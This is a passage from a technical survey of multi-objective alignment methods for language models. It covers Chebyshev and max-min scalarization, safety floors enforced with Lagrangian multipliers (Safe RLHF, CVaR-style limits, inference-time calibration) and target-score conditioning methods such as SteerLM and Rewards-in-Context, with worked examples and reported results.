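A developer can apply the formula to a policy's average rewards or to the rewards of each response, and this choice can reverse the ranking of policies. Applying it to the averages is a form of SER and ranks the even mixture of A and C first. If the developer instead scores each response and then averages the scores, which is a form of ESR, B ranks ahead of every mixture of A and C, with a score of 0.3 against 0.5.

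The contrast remains with a KL penalty. Suppose the weights are equal, $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model writes A, B and C equally often. If the developer uses the negative of each response's largest weighted shortfall as its reward, the trained model writes B 79% of the time. If the developer applies the same formula to the averages, the share is 23%. That is higher than the 15.5% from equal linear weights only because the weighted shortfalls are on a smaller scale, so the penalty has more effect.

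*DPRM* (2026) is about models that generate molecules and other sequences by filling in tokens in a learned order. It uses the per-response version for scientific tasks in which every property of a sample must be competitive. Its reward adds a small weighted sum to the smooth formula to break near-ties.

Training on averages is harder, because no single response has a score of its own until the averages of the whole policy are known. Qiu and colleagues handle this by rewriting the maximum as

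$$\max_i \, w_i(z_i - J_i(\pi)) = \max_{\mathbf{p}} \, \sum_i p_i\, w_i (z_i - J_i(\pi)),$$

where the $p_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. For fixed $\mathbf{p}$ this is an ordinary weighted sum with weights $p_i w_i$. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy on that sum and shifting $\mathbf{p}$ towards the rewards that lag behind. It also trains one auxiliary policy per reward to estimate the ideal point. They prove that the number of episodes needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but only for stochastic policies. Deterministic policies, for which Chebyshev scalarization can reach outcomes that linear weights cannot, remain an open problem for this approach.

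The rewriting shows that Chebyshev training on averages amounts to linear training with weights that keep changing. If the weights settle with the policy at a point on a flat stretch, they settle at the values that give every point on that stretch the same linear score. The earlier changes in the weights steer the policy to one mixture instead of another.

### Tests on language models

Panacea gave an early comparison in 2024. Zhong and colleagues proved that their design recovers the whole front with either rule, under the same assumptions, and then trained both versions with DPO on a dataset labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored each model by how often it gave the better of two labelled responses the larger increase in probability over the reference model. Hypervolume should be high, and sparsity, which measures the gaps between neighbouring points, should be low:

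| Starting model | Measure | Linear | Chebyshev | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7 billion parameters | Hypervolume | 0.322 | 0.317 | 0.319 |
| | Sparsity | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Hypervolume | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.318 |
| | Sparsity | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Linear weights did slightly better on hypervolume with both models. The differences are so small that another training run might reverse them, but they show no sign of a region that only Chebyshev scalarization could reach. More surprisingly, the Chebyshev models were spaced less evenly than the linear ones, and much less evenly on Llama 1, even though using a separate setting for every point should spread the results out.

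Li and colleagues found the opposite with their hierarchical experts, for which Chebyshev training was the more reliable of the two. It is hard to say why because the two systems differ in many ways, but a poorly chosen $\mu$ or ideal point could change which method is more reliable.

Smooth Chebyshev scalarization also doesn't prevent one objective from falling while the others improve. It was among the methods that lost accuracy in Lu and Jiang's tests of small models. In their tests of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy again fell on every model except Qwen3-8B-Base.

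The strongest recent result is for protein language models. *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization* (Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani, 2026) extends DPO to several rewards. Its algorithm, STOMP, learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. It applies the smooth formula to the training objectives instead of to the rewards themselves, and standardizes each reward using its distribution in the data. When used to align three protein language models on three laboratory datasets, STOMP achieved the highest hypervolume in eight of nine settings.

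This is good evidence for STOMP as a whole but weaker evidence for the Chebyshev part, because STOMP also standardizes its rewards, and that alone may be enough to beat other methods. Bhatnagar and colleagues name chatbots as a possible use but tested only proteins. Proteins may suit the method better than chatbots do, since a laboratory that needs an enzyme to be both active and specific cannot average two enzymes that each have one of these properties.

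In *ST-PARM*, Yin and Shen also use a smooth Chebyshev reward model for proteins, but they leave the language model frozen and steer it during generation. They argue that linear weights explore non-convex regions poorly and that standard training on pairwise comparisons amplifies noise from unreliable evaluators. Their reward model is meant to address both problems, so any improvement again has more than one possible source.

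Changing only the scalarization formula can make little difference to the results. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) compares a weighted sum with plain, augmented and smooth Chebyshev scalarization in a method that uses generative models to search for better designs from existing data. All four raised hypervolume by between 3.6% and 4.6%.

In robotics, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) warn in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that a fixed Chebyshev rule often makes gradients noisy and training unstable. Their results support this. With weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), they report higher averages for linear weights than for plain Chebyshev on all five scores, for instance 273 against 241 on one of them, although the spreads on that score are large (34 and 57). Their method, which adjusts $\mu$ during training, beat linear weights on most of the scores,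 while fixed values of $\mu$ generally did not.

The theoretical guarantees here are weak. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine weighted Chebyshev scalarization with a standard reinforcement learning method and test it on data from a video recommendation service. With neural networks, they note, even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard to find, so they guarantee only Pareto stationarity, which means that no small change in the parameters improves every reward at once. The number of samples in their guarantee depends on the smallest weight, so the amount of data needed can depend on where the user puts the slider.

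### Estimating the ideal point and choosing units

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which response a weighted sum selects, but Chebyshev scalarization depends on where the ideal point lies. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives one garbled response 2 points for thoroughness, and the developers take the ideal point from the highest scores in their data, so it becomes (2, 1). At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are then 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. The bad score has therefore moved the equal-weight choice to the essay, A, at the end of the front, and this remains the choice even if the model may mix responses.

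*Learning Where to Steer* sets the ideal point to the highest value of each objective in the data, which takes little compute but is exposed to such errors. Training a specialist for each reward gives a better estimate but requires an extra training run per reward. A user could also choose the reference point herself, which would make it a target.

This is harder with reward models trained on comparisons. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, so a shortfall from one ideal point shared by all prompts has no clear meaning. A developer who applies the formula to each response would need an ideal value for every prompt, perhaps the best score among a sample of responses.

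Units matter as much as they do for linear weights. If the developers multiply brevity by 4, B becomes (0.4, 1.6), C becomes (0, 4) and the ideal becomes (1, 4). At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are 2 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so the user gets C, the one-line reply. The same conversion as for linear weights, to (0.8, 0.2), restores the old choice.

The smoothing parameter $\mu$ also has units, and *Learning Where to Steer* sets it to 10% of the objectives' range. *How to make the most of your masked language model* (2026), on protein design, converts each score to a z-score before ranking single sequences with the smooth formula. It uses no separate $\mu$, so increasing all the weights together brings the ranking closer to a plain maximum. The z-scores come from the current candidates and change as the search makes more edits, so the same weights can express a different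 trade-off at each stage.

### Max-min training

A simpler variant of Chebyshev scalarization drops the weights and the ideal point and maximizes the lowest average reward. It gives the same answer as Chebyshev scalarization with equal weights if the ideal value is the same for every reward. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study this rule as a way to treat the objectives fairly, and note that adding weights lets a developer recover the rest of a convex front.

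When the rewards have different best achievable values, the two rules can select very different points. On a straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 0.3), max-min training selects (0.23, 0.23), where the rewards are equal. Chebyshev scalarization with equal weights selects (0.77, 0.07), where both rewards are 0.23 below their best values. Neither choice is obviously fair. Max-min training gives up most of the first reward because the second cannot exceed 0.3, while Chebyshev scalarization leaves the second reward at less than a quarter of its maximum.

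Park and colleagues use an example much like A, B and C, with three actions scored (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The best policy under max-min takes each of the first two actions half the time and averages 1.5 on both rewards. To find this policy, they look for the linear weights that minimize the best achievable weighted sum. Equal weights do this, giving a value of 1.5, which matches the best achievable minimum.

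But at equal weights the first two actions tie, and an algorithm that always takes one of them gets a minimum of 0, so the correct weights are not enough to identify the correct policy. Park and colleagues break the tie by adding an entropy bonus. At strength 0.1, the policy takes each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time and the third 0.3%. A user who judges each response by its lower score would want the third action every time.

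## Minimum acceptable levels instead of weights

Max-min training raises the lowest reward as far as it can. Some users have a simpler wish: one reward only has to be good enough, and the model should then do its best on another. A school might want answers that are as helpful as possible, as long as average harmlessness is at least $c$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{help}}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{harmless}}(\pi) \ge c.$$

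This minimum level, or floor, suits must-haves because no amount of helpfulness makes up for falling below it. Roijers and colleagues point out that a policy that fails a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, however well it does otherwise. Extra harmlessness above the floor doesn't count. People use similar cutoffs when they screen options.

On the straight front from the essay A = (1, 0) to the one-line reply C = (0, 1), where the coordinates are thoroughness and brevity, requiring brevity of at least 0.7 leaves only the points from (0.3, 0.7) to (0, 1). The most thorough of these is (0.3, 0.7), so the user gets three essays for every seven one-line replies. With equal weights, this mixture would tie with every other point on the line.

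### How training finds the weight

Developers usually handle a floor with the Lagrangian method, which puts a price on missing it. The price is a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. If thoroughness is the first reward and brevity the second, training works with

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_1(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_2(\pi) - c\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda c$ is a constant, so the best policy maximizes an ordinary weighted sum with weights 1 and $\lambda$. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current multiplier, then measures the average of the second reward and updates the multiplier:

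$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - J_2(\pi))\big).$$

While the model is below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and brevity gets more weight in the next round. When the model is above the floor, $\lambda$ falls, and if it reaches zero, the floor has no influence.

Suppose there is no KL penalty, the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, and training finds the best policy in every round. At $\lambda = 0$ the model writes only essays, whose brevity is 0.7 below the floor, so over three rounds $\lambda$ rises to 0.35, 0.70 and 1.05. Brevity is now worth more than thoroughness, and the model switches to one-line replies. These exceed the floor by 0.3, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.90 and the model returns to essays. In the long run, the model writes one-line replies in about 70% of rounds and essays in the rest. This averages to 0.3 for thoroughness and 0.7 for brevity, but a developer who keeps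 only the last model will probably get one that writes only essays or only one-line replies.

Knowing the right multiplier in advance would not help here, because all points on the line score the same at $\lambda = 1$. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) warns against fixing the multiplier and training on the resulting sum, a mistake known as the scalarization fallacy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the final policy converges, not just the average over rounds. Its formulation keeps users' ordinary weights for the soft objectives and uses multipliers only for the hard ones.

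A KL penalty removes the ties, and with small enough steps the policy and the multiplier both settle. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference model that writes replies half the time, they settle at $\lambda \approx 1.17$, where the model writes replies 70% of the time. If the developers switch to a reference model that writes replies 80% of the time, the old multiplier would give 90% replies. Training with the floor lowers the multiplier to about 0.89, so the user still gets (0.3, 0.7). The user's floor stays the same even though the weight needed to meet it depends on the model and the prompts.

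Setting a floor also saves the user from tuning the multiplier by hand, which few people would get right because small changes have large effects. At $\beta = 0.05$ with the even reference, raising the multiplier from 1.04 to 1.06 raises replies from 69% to 77%.

Implementations differ in how they update the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, updates its logarithm, using a moving average of the cost (a score for harm, so that a limit on cost is a floor on harmlessness):

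$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k).$$

Updating $\ln\lambda$ rather than $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive. But the same excess cost changes $\ln\lambda$ a hundred times less at $\lambda = 0.01$ than at $\lambda = 1$, so a multiplier that has become very small increases again slowly. The method also divides the training losses by $1+\lambda$, so the weights become $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

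*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of a moving multiplier. If the penalty applies only to the shortfall, it can even break the tie on the straight front. Maximizing

$$J_1(\pi) - \nu \max\big(0,\; 0.7 - J_2(\pi)\big)$$

selects exactly (0.3, 0.7) for any $\nu$ above 1. The developer has to know only that the penalty is large enough, though a very large one can make training unstable.

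A floor can specify a choice that no weights would select, but the multiplier method may still fail to find it. Suppose the model must always give the same response and the floor on brevity is 0.3. The essay falls below the floor, and the two-paragraph answer B = (0.4, 0.4) is more thorough than the one-line reply, so B is the right choice. But the multiplier method maximizes a weighted sum at every step, and either A or C always has a higher sum than B. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) acknowledges that, for neural networks, the method does not guarantee that the final result meets the constraints.

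### Floors on averages and floors on responses

A floor of 0.9 on average harmlessness allows one response in ten to score 0 if the others score 1, so it does not help someone who judges each response on its own.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score cost. They began with the stricter requirement that every response have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible responses, they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable margin. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for using an average.

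Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem safety compensation. In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although its second answer is unsafe. Their remedy counts only the excess above zero:

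$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big].$$

With the new penalty, a very safe answer can no longer compensate for an unsafe one. One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer, but training with the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

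The average excess is never negative, so nothing in this method lowers the multiplier. A language model normally gives every response some small probability, so the excess never quite reaches zero either. The developer has to stop at some point, and in practice the user gets a low rate of unsafe responses instead of a guarantee that there will be none.

The user who accepts only B, because she wants at least 0.3 on both rewards, needs the minimums to apply to each response. If they apply to averages, an even mixture of A and C passes with (0.5, 0.5), even though she rejects every response it produces.

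A floor is easy to enforce at generation time when the model writes several candidates, because a program can discard those below the floor and pick the best of the rest. But if the model writes A, B and C equally often, there is a 20% chance that none of four candidates passes, and the system then has to try again, refuse, or lower the floor. The program also relies on the reward model's scores, so a harmful response that scores above the floor still gets through.

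### Limits on frequency and severity

Between an average and a strict rule for every response lies the chance constraint, which limits how often a response may fall short:

$$P\big(r_2(x,y) \ge c\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one response in twenty may fall below the floor. For a language model, this is mathematically no harder than a floor on an average, because the probability of meeting the floor is the average of a reward that is 1 when a response meets it and 0 otherwise, so the Lagrangian method applies unchanged. If the user requires 90% of responses to score at least 0.3 on both rewards and otherwise wants thoroughness, the best policy produces B 90% of the time and A the other 10%.

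A chance constraint doesn't measure how bad the failures are. If a model scores 1 on 95% of its responses, it meets a floor of 0.7 with $\delta = 0.05$ whether the remaining 5% score 0.69 or 0.1. A developer who cares about the difference can set a minimum for the average score of the worst 5%, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, tested both ideas with a method called RAD. It compares the model's costs with those of a reference model at every quantile, from the safest responses to the most harmful, and requires a minimum total improvement. The developer chooses how much each quantile counts. Putting all the weight on one quantile resembles a chance constraint, and spreading it over the upper tail gives CVaR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each method, and the cost model from training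 judged the results:

| Training | Safe responses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | 0 |
| Safe RLHF, limit on average cost | 93% | 0 |
| RAD, all quantiles equal | 92% | 5 |
| RAD, one quantile | 88% | 10 |
| RAD, worst tail (CVaR) | 97% | 0 |

The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which is what a developer worried about rare disasters would want. The reward model also rated it less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged its responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's 28.6% of the time and more harmful 24.9% of the time. The standard deviations were 7.8 and 6.6 points, so this test doesn't show that either method is less harmful. RAD also adds up only the improvements, so it guarantees the required reduction in tail risk only if no quantile that counts toward that risk gets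 worse.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering, an older rule from multi-objective reinforcement learning, ranks the objectives instead. For every reward except the last, it counts a score only up to the floor, so all acceptable scores tie and the next reward breaks the tie. If brevity comes first, with a floor of 0.3, and thoroughness second, A loses because it falls below the floor. B and C tie on brevity, and B wins because it is more thorough.

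Unlike a strict constraint, this rule still selects a response when none reaches the floor. If only A and B are available and the floor is 0.5, it selects B, whose brevity of 0.4 is closer to the floor. But it allows no trade-off below the floor. A response with a brevity of 0.41 beats one with 0.40 even if the second is far more thorough, so small errors in the reward model can change which response is selected.

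### Evidence from language models

Dai and colleagues put the Alpaca-7B model through three rounds of Safe RLHF. On their test prompts, the share of responses that human labelers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale, which is based on wins in direct comparisons. The limit on harmfulness was only one cause of these changes, because each round also added new labels and new reward models, and from the second round the researchers attacked the model to find prompts on which it still failed.

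A more direct test compared one round of Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more sacrificed one objective to the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but, by GPT-4's judgment, still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, fixing the weight at the final multiplier should give an equally good optimum when there are no ties, so Safe RLHF's advantage must come from a weight that the seven values missed or from the way the multiplier changed during training. In either case, the method is useful to a developer because it found a good trade-off in one run.

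Moskovitz and colleagues introduced constrained RLHF the same year to address a different problem, the tendency of models to exploit reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. Developers first find the score above which higher scores no longer mean better responses. They then train the model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the reference model. The multiplier on the reward takes the place of $1/\beta$, so the developer chooses a level of reward instead of a penalty strength.

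More recent methods apply floors without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) borrows satisficing from Simon, but it maximizes one main reward, whereas Simon's chooser stops at the first acceptable option. A preliminary test supports using a floor. The test scored a 7-billion-parameter model's responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless.

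SITAlign considers ten possible next tokens at each step. It estimates the final rewards for each token by sampling continuations, then calculates approximate multipliers and adjusts the token probabilities. The floor therefore applies to an expected reward at each step, so a finished response can still fall below it.

SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of a decoder that uses a weighted sum. The weighted decoder did better on harmlessness, so the two may have reached different trade-offs, and another weight might have closed the gap in helpfulness. The test of different minimum acceptable levels is more informative. Raising the minimum improved harmlessness and reduced helpfulness, but beyond some point harmlessness hardly improved further.

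Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find one multiplier before the system goes into use. Their method, LARA, samples responses from the reference model on a small set of prompts and uses them to estimate the average cost at any $\lambda$. For the KL-penalized optimum, this cost changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[c] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(c)\big],$$

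so it never increases with $\lambda$, and a binary search finds the value at which it meets the limit. The system then picks the candidate with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave $\lambda = 0.6$. Smaller values broke the limit on average cost, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, however, the scores were nearly the same at 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but it is also unclear how much difference a reader would notice between the responses.

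The claim that the calibrated multiplier is exact for best-of-n reranking is too strong. With the even reference model and $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier for a floor of 0.7 on brevity is 1.17. A program that reranks four candidates with this multiplier picks a brief reply whenever at least one candidate is brief, which happens 94% of the time instead of 70%.

Multipliers alone do not make training reliable. In Lu and Jiang's comparison, the Lagrangian method improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but was among the methods that lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base.

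### When a floor is impossible or misleading

A user may set floors that no policy can meet. On the straight front, floors of 0.6 on both thoroughness and brevity are impossible because the two averages sum to 1. If a developer maximizes a third reward under these floors, the multipliers keep growing and the third reward soon has almost no effect. Impossible floors are rarely a problem for harmlessness. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* assumes that some policy exceeds the floor by a margin and notes that such a conservative policy is not hard to obtain. A model that refuses most requests would often meet the floor. For other objectives, the system should tell the user that the floors conflict and show which levels are possible.

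Floors also need a reward whose level means something. With Bradley-Terry scores, a floor on the average works if developers set it relative to the reference model on the same prompts, but the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores rules out a common floor for single responses. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by having annotators label each response as safe or unsafe in addition to comparing responses. They trained the cost model so that

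$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big),$$

which makes a cost of 0 the point at which the two labels are equally likely. The cost model in the third round still misclassified about 14% of test responses, so a response that passes may be unsafe.

The calibration also has to fit the prompts that users send. Chittepu and colleagues warn that LARA's multiplier may be wrong for prompts outside the calibration set. They suggest recalculating it on many random resamples of that set and using one of the higher values.

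A strict floor of 0.7 on each response rejects 0.69 and 0.1 alike. This may be right for a legal requirement, but it is usually silly for brevity, where a penalty that grows with the shortfall fits better. For example, a penalty of $\nu \max(0,\, 0.3 - r_2)$ on each response for lack of brevity makes B the best of the three once $\nu$ exceeds 2, while a response that misses the floor by 0.01 loses very little. The user then needs an exchange rate again, but only for responses below the floor.

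Choosing the level can be as hard as choosing a weight. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* uses multipliers to restore a model's safety while limiting how much of a desired change in behaviour is lost. The limit is the smallest value that brought safety close to its original level in tests, so the developers had to look at results before setting it. The multiplier can help because it shows how much of the other quality is lost when the floor rises slightly. On the straight front the multiplier is 1, so lowering the floor on brevity from 0.70 to 0.65 gains 0.05 of thoroughness, and the user can decide whether to make that trade.

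## Asking for target levels instead of weights

Instead of only setting a floor, a user can name the level she wants for every reward, such as "verbosity 2, helpfulness 4" on scales from 0 to 4, and the system gets as close as it can. This suits qualities like verbosity, where the best level is often in the middle. A weight on verbosity always favors longer answers, or shorter ones if the developer reverses the sign, but a user can set a target of medium length.

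### Wierzbicki's reference points

Wierzbicki (1979) developed a theory of such targets in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, followed by a book chapter of the same title in 1980. He doubted that decision makers think in weights and trade-offs. He argued that people go shopping with a list of things to get, and may buy a few extras if they have money left. In his method, the decision maker therefore sets an aspiration level for each objective, and together these levels form a reference point.

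Goal programming, an older method, looks for the outcome closest to the target. If the target is too modest, the search stops there, even though better outcomes are available. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) compares this to Simon's satisficing and argues that a computer program should do better. If the target is out of reach, the program should return an efficient outcome that falls about equally short on every objective. If the target is on the front, the program should return exactly that point, and if the target is too modest, it should improve on every objective about equally.

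An achievement function does all of this. If the rewards have comparable scales and $a_i$ is the aspiration level for reward $i$, its simplest form is

$$\sigma(\mathbf{v}) = \min_i\,(v_i - a_i) + \varepsilon \sum_i (v_i - a_i),$$

and the program picks the outcome with the highest value. This is the augmented Chebyshev formula with equal weights and the user's target in place of the ideal point, so it also works on non-convex fronts.

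Suppose the model can mix the essay A and the one-line reply C, and a user asks for average thoroughness of 0.8 and average brevity of 0.6. No policy can reach this target, because the two averages sum to at most 1. With a share $s$ of essays, the differences from her target are $s - 0.8$ and $0.4 - s$. These always sum to −0.4, so the best mixture makes them equal, at $s = 0.6$. She gets (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.2 short on both.

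The 1979 procedure also shows her one alternative for each objective, which it finds by shifting that objective's target by the distance between her target and the answer. Here the alternatives are (0.74, 0.26) and (0.46, 0.54). She learns what is possible from the three outcomes without stating a weight, and can accept one of them or revise her target. If she lowers the target for thoroughness to 0.5, the next answer is (0.45, 0.55).

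If she had asked for only (0.45, 0.45), the model could have met the target exactly by writing the two-paragraph answer B half the time and A or C otherwise. Goal programming would return that mix, while the achievement function returns (0.5, 0.5). If the model must always give the same response, the achievement function selects B for her first target of (0.8, 0.6). With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, B scores −0.43, A scores −0.62 and C scores −0.82.

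Wierzbicki proved that, when the achievable outcomes form a convex set, the gap between target and answer shrinks to zero as long as each revision moves far enough towards the front. The proof doesn't show that the user ends up at the outcome she likes best. He considered that question irrelevant because the procedure is meant to find a compromise between goals and does not assume a utility function.

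Units still matter when the target is out of reach. If the developers multiply brevity by 4 and convert the target to (0.8, 2.4), the simple formula returns a result equivalent to (0.48, 0.52) in the old units, instead of (0.6, 0.4). A later version divides each difference by the distance between the target and the best achievable value of that reward. With either set of units, its result is equivalent to (0.67, 0.33) in the old units.

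### Training on responses labelled with scores

Wierzbicki's program searches for an outcome each time the user sets a target. Instead, language models that accept targets learn beforehand what responses with different scores look like. SteerLM, an early method of this kind, starts with a model that predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. Developers use this model to label a large set of responses, then fine-tune the language model to write each response given the prompt and the response's scores. A user can then enter the scores she wants. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using labels from 0 to 4.

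If the model learned the data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each response when the user requests scores $\mathbf{a}$:

$$\pi(y \mid x, \mathbf{a}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)\; P(\mathbf{a} \mid x, y).$$

If every response has definite scores, only responses with exactly the requested scores get any probability. In the three-response example, a request for (0.4, 0.4) therefore produces B every time, even though no linear weights favour B. The target applies to each response, which is what a user who judges responses one at a time needs.

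But such a model has the same weakness as goal programming. When she asks for (0.3, 0.3), the model writes a response with those scores if the data contain one, even though B is better on both. No response in the data scores (0.8, 0.6), so if she asks for that, the result depends on how the network generalizes.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM does not explicitly enforce the requested attributes. The paper's revised version samples several responses from the trained model and uses a KL loss to move the model closer to the distribution in the formula above.

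*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a second round of training. The model first learns from prompts that state levels, such as helpfulness 5 and harmlessness 1. It then learns from pairs of responses, where training favours the response that does better under the stated levels. A user can set levels for some objectives while the model does as well as it can on the others.

Recent work uses the same idea in narrower roles. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a SteerLM-style model on 361,018 conversations as a baseline for its own method, which learns from signals extracted from each reply instead of written levels. *e1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to let users set how much effort a model puts into reasoning. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with a length penalty was highly sensitive to the penalty's coefficient. The paper's own reward, which accounts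 for the model's average length, needed no such coefficient and was more robust.

### Turning weights into target scores

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, also write scores into the prompt, after converting each reward to a z-score. But users still state weights, which the system converts into target scores.

The simplest conversion is proportional, so a weight of 0.3 requests a score 30% of the way from the lowest to the highest in the data. At equal weights this asks for only middling scores on both rewards, and it gave worse fronts in tests. Yang and colleagues instead derive targets from an optimization problem:

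$$\max_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le 1,$$

where $z_i$ is the score on reward $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $p$ sets the assumed shape of the front. With $p = 2$ the front is a quarter circle, and each target is the weight divided by $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. With $p = \infty$ there is no trade-off at all, so the solution is the maximum on every reward whatever the weights. To make the weights count again, Yang and colleagues lower the target for any reward whose weight is below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of rewards. They used this adjusted version in their main experiments. For two rewards, the conversions give these targets:

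| Weights | Proportional | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.11, 0.99) | (0.20, 1) |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.39, 0.92) | (0.60, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |

The conversion assumes that each reward rises linearly with the score requested for it and does not depend on the other requests. It also assumes a shape for the front instead of measuring it. On the straight front from A to C, the last two targets in the bottom row are impossible. This may do little harm if the model responds to an impossible request with a good compromise. Yang and colleagues found very similar fronts with $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$, which suggests that the requested numbers mainly push the model towards high scores and that their exact values matter less.

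Few responses in the original data are near the front, so after the first round of training the model generates 20,000 more with ambitious targets. The method keeps those that score above the 70th percentile on at least one reward. With Llama-2 7B, the resulting fronts lay outside those of rewarded soups and of separate training for each weight vector. Training with one round of new responses took 103.6 GPU hours, compared with 622.7 for rewarded soups and 1,477.1 for separate training.

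Gu and colleagues object that the adjusted conversion sets the target to the maximum for every reward with a large enough weight, so differences among those weights are lost. With three rewards, for example, weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) both become the target (1, 1, 0.3), although users with these weights disagree about which reward matters most. The objection is weaker with two rewards, because every weight vector still gets its own target.

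Their own method, ParetoHqD, trains a separate model for each weight vector on 100 stored responses near a ray through the reward space, then on 50 generated ones. They compared it with Rewards-in-Context on helpfulness and harmlessness, using Llama-2 7B and 11 weight vectors:

| Measure | Rewards-in-Context | ParetoHqD |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.633 | 0.753 |
| Collapsed responses | 41.9% | 7.0% |
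| GPU hours | 132.5 | 55.9 |
| Models to store | 1 | 11 |

A response counts as collapsed if it has fewer than five words or repeats a short phrase more than three times. Longer responses are more likely to meet the second criterion, and the original Llama-2 model already had a collapse rate of 18.6%. Almost all of the improvement in the collapse rate seems to come from training on a few high-scoring responses, not from replacing weighted sums, which Gu and colleagues blame for the collapse. When they chose equally small training sets by weighted sum in an ablation, the collapse rate after the first stage was 6.7%, against 6.1% with the ray.

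Choosing by ray spread the models more widely along the front than choosing by weighted sum, even in the original data, where the front of stored responses was convex. Gu and colleagues had to construct a subset whose front had a concave region to show the weighted sum missing part of the front.

### How accurately models hit a target

A user who enters a target wants to know how close the response will come to it, and hypervolume does not measure this. Yang and colleagues show that the scores their model obtains rise with the scores requested, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. If a model obtained scores of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 when asked for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be perfect, yet the model would miss four of the five targets by at least 0.9.

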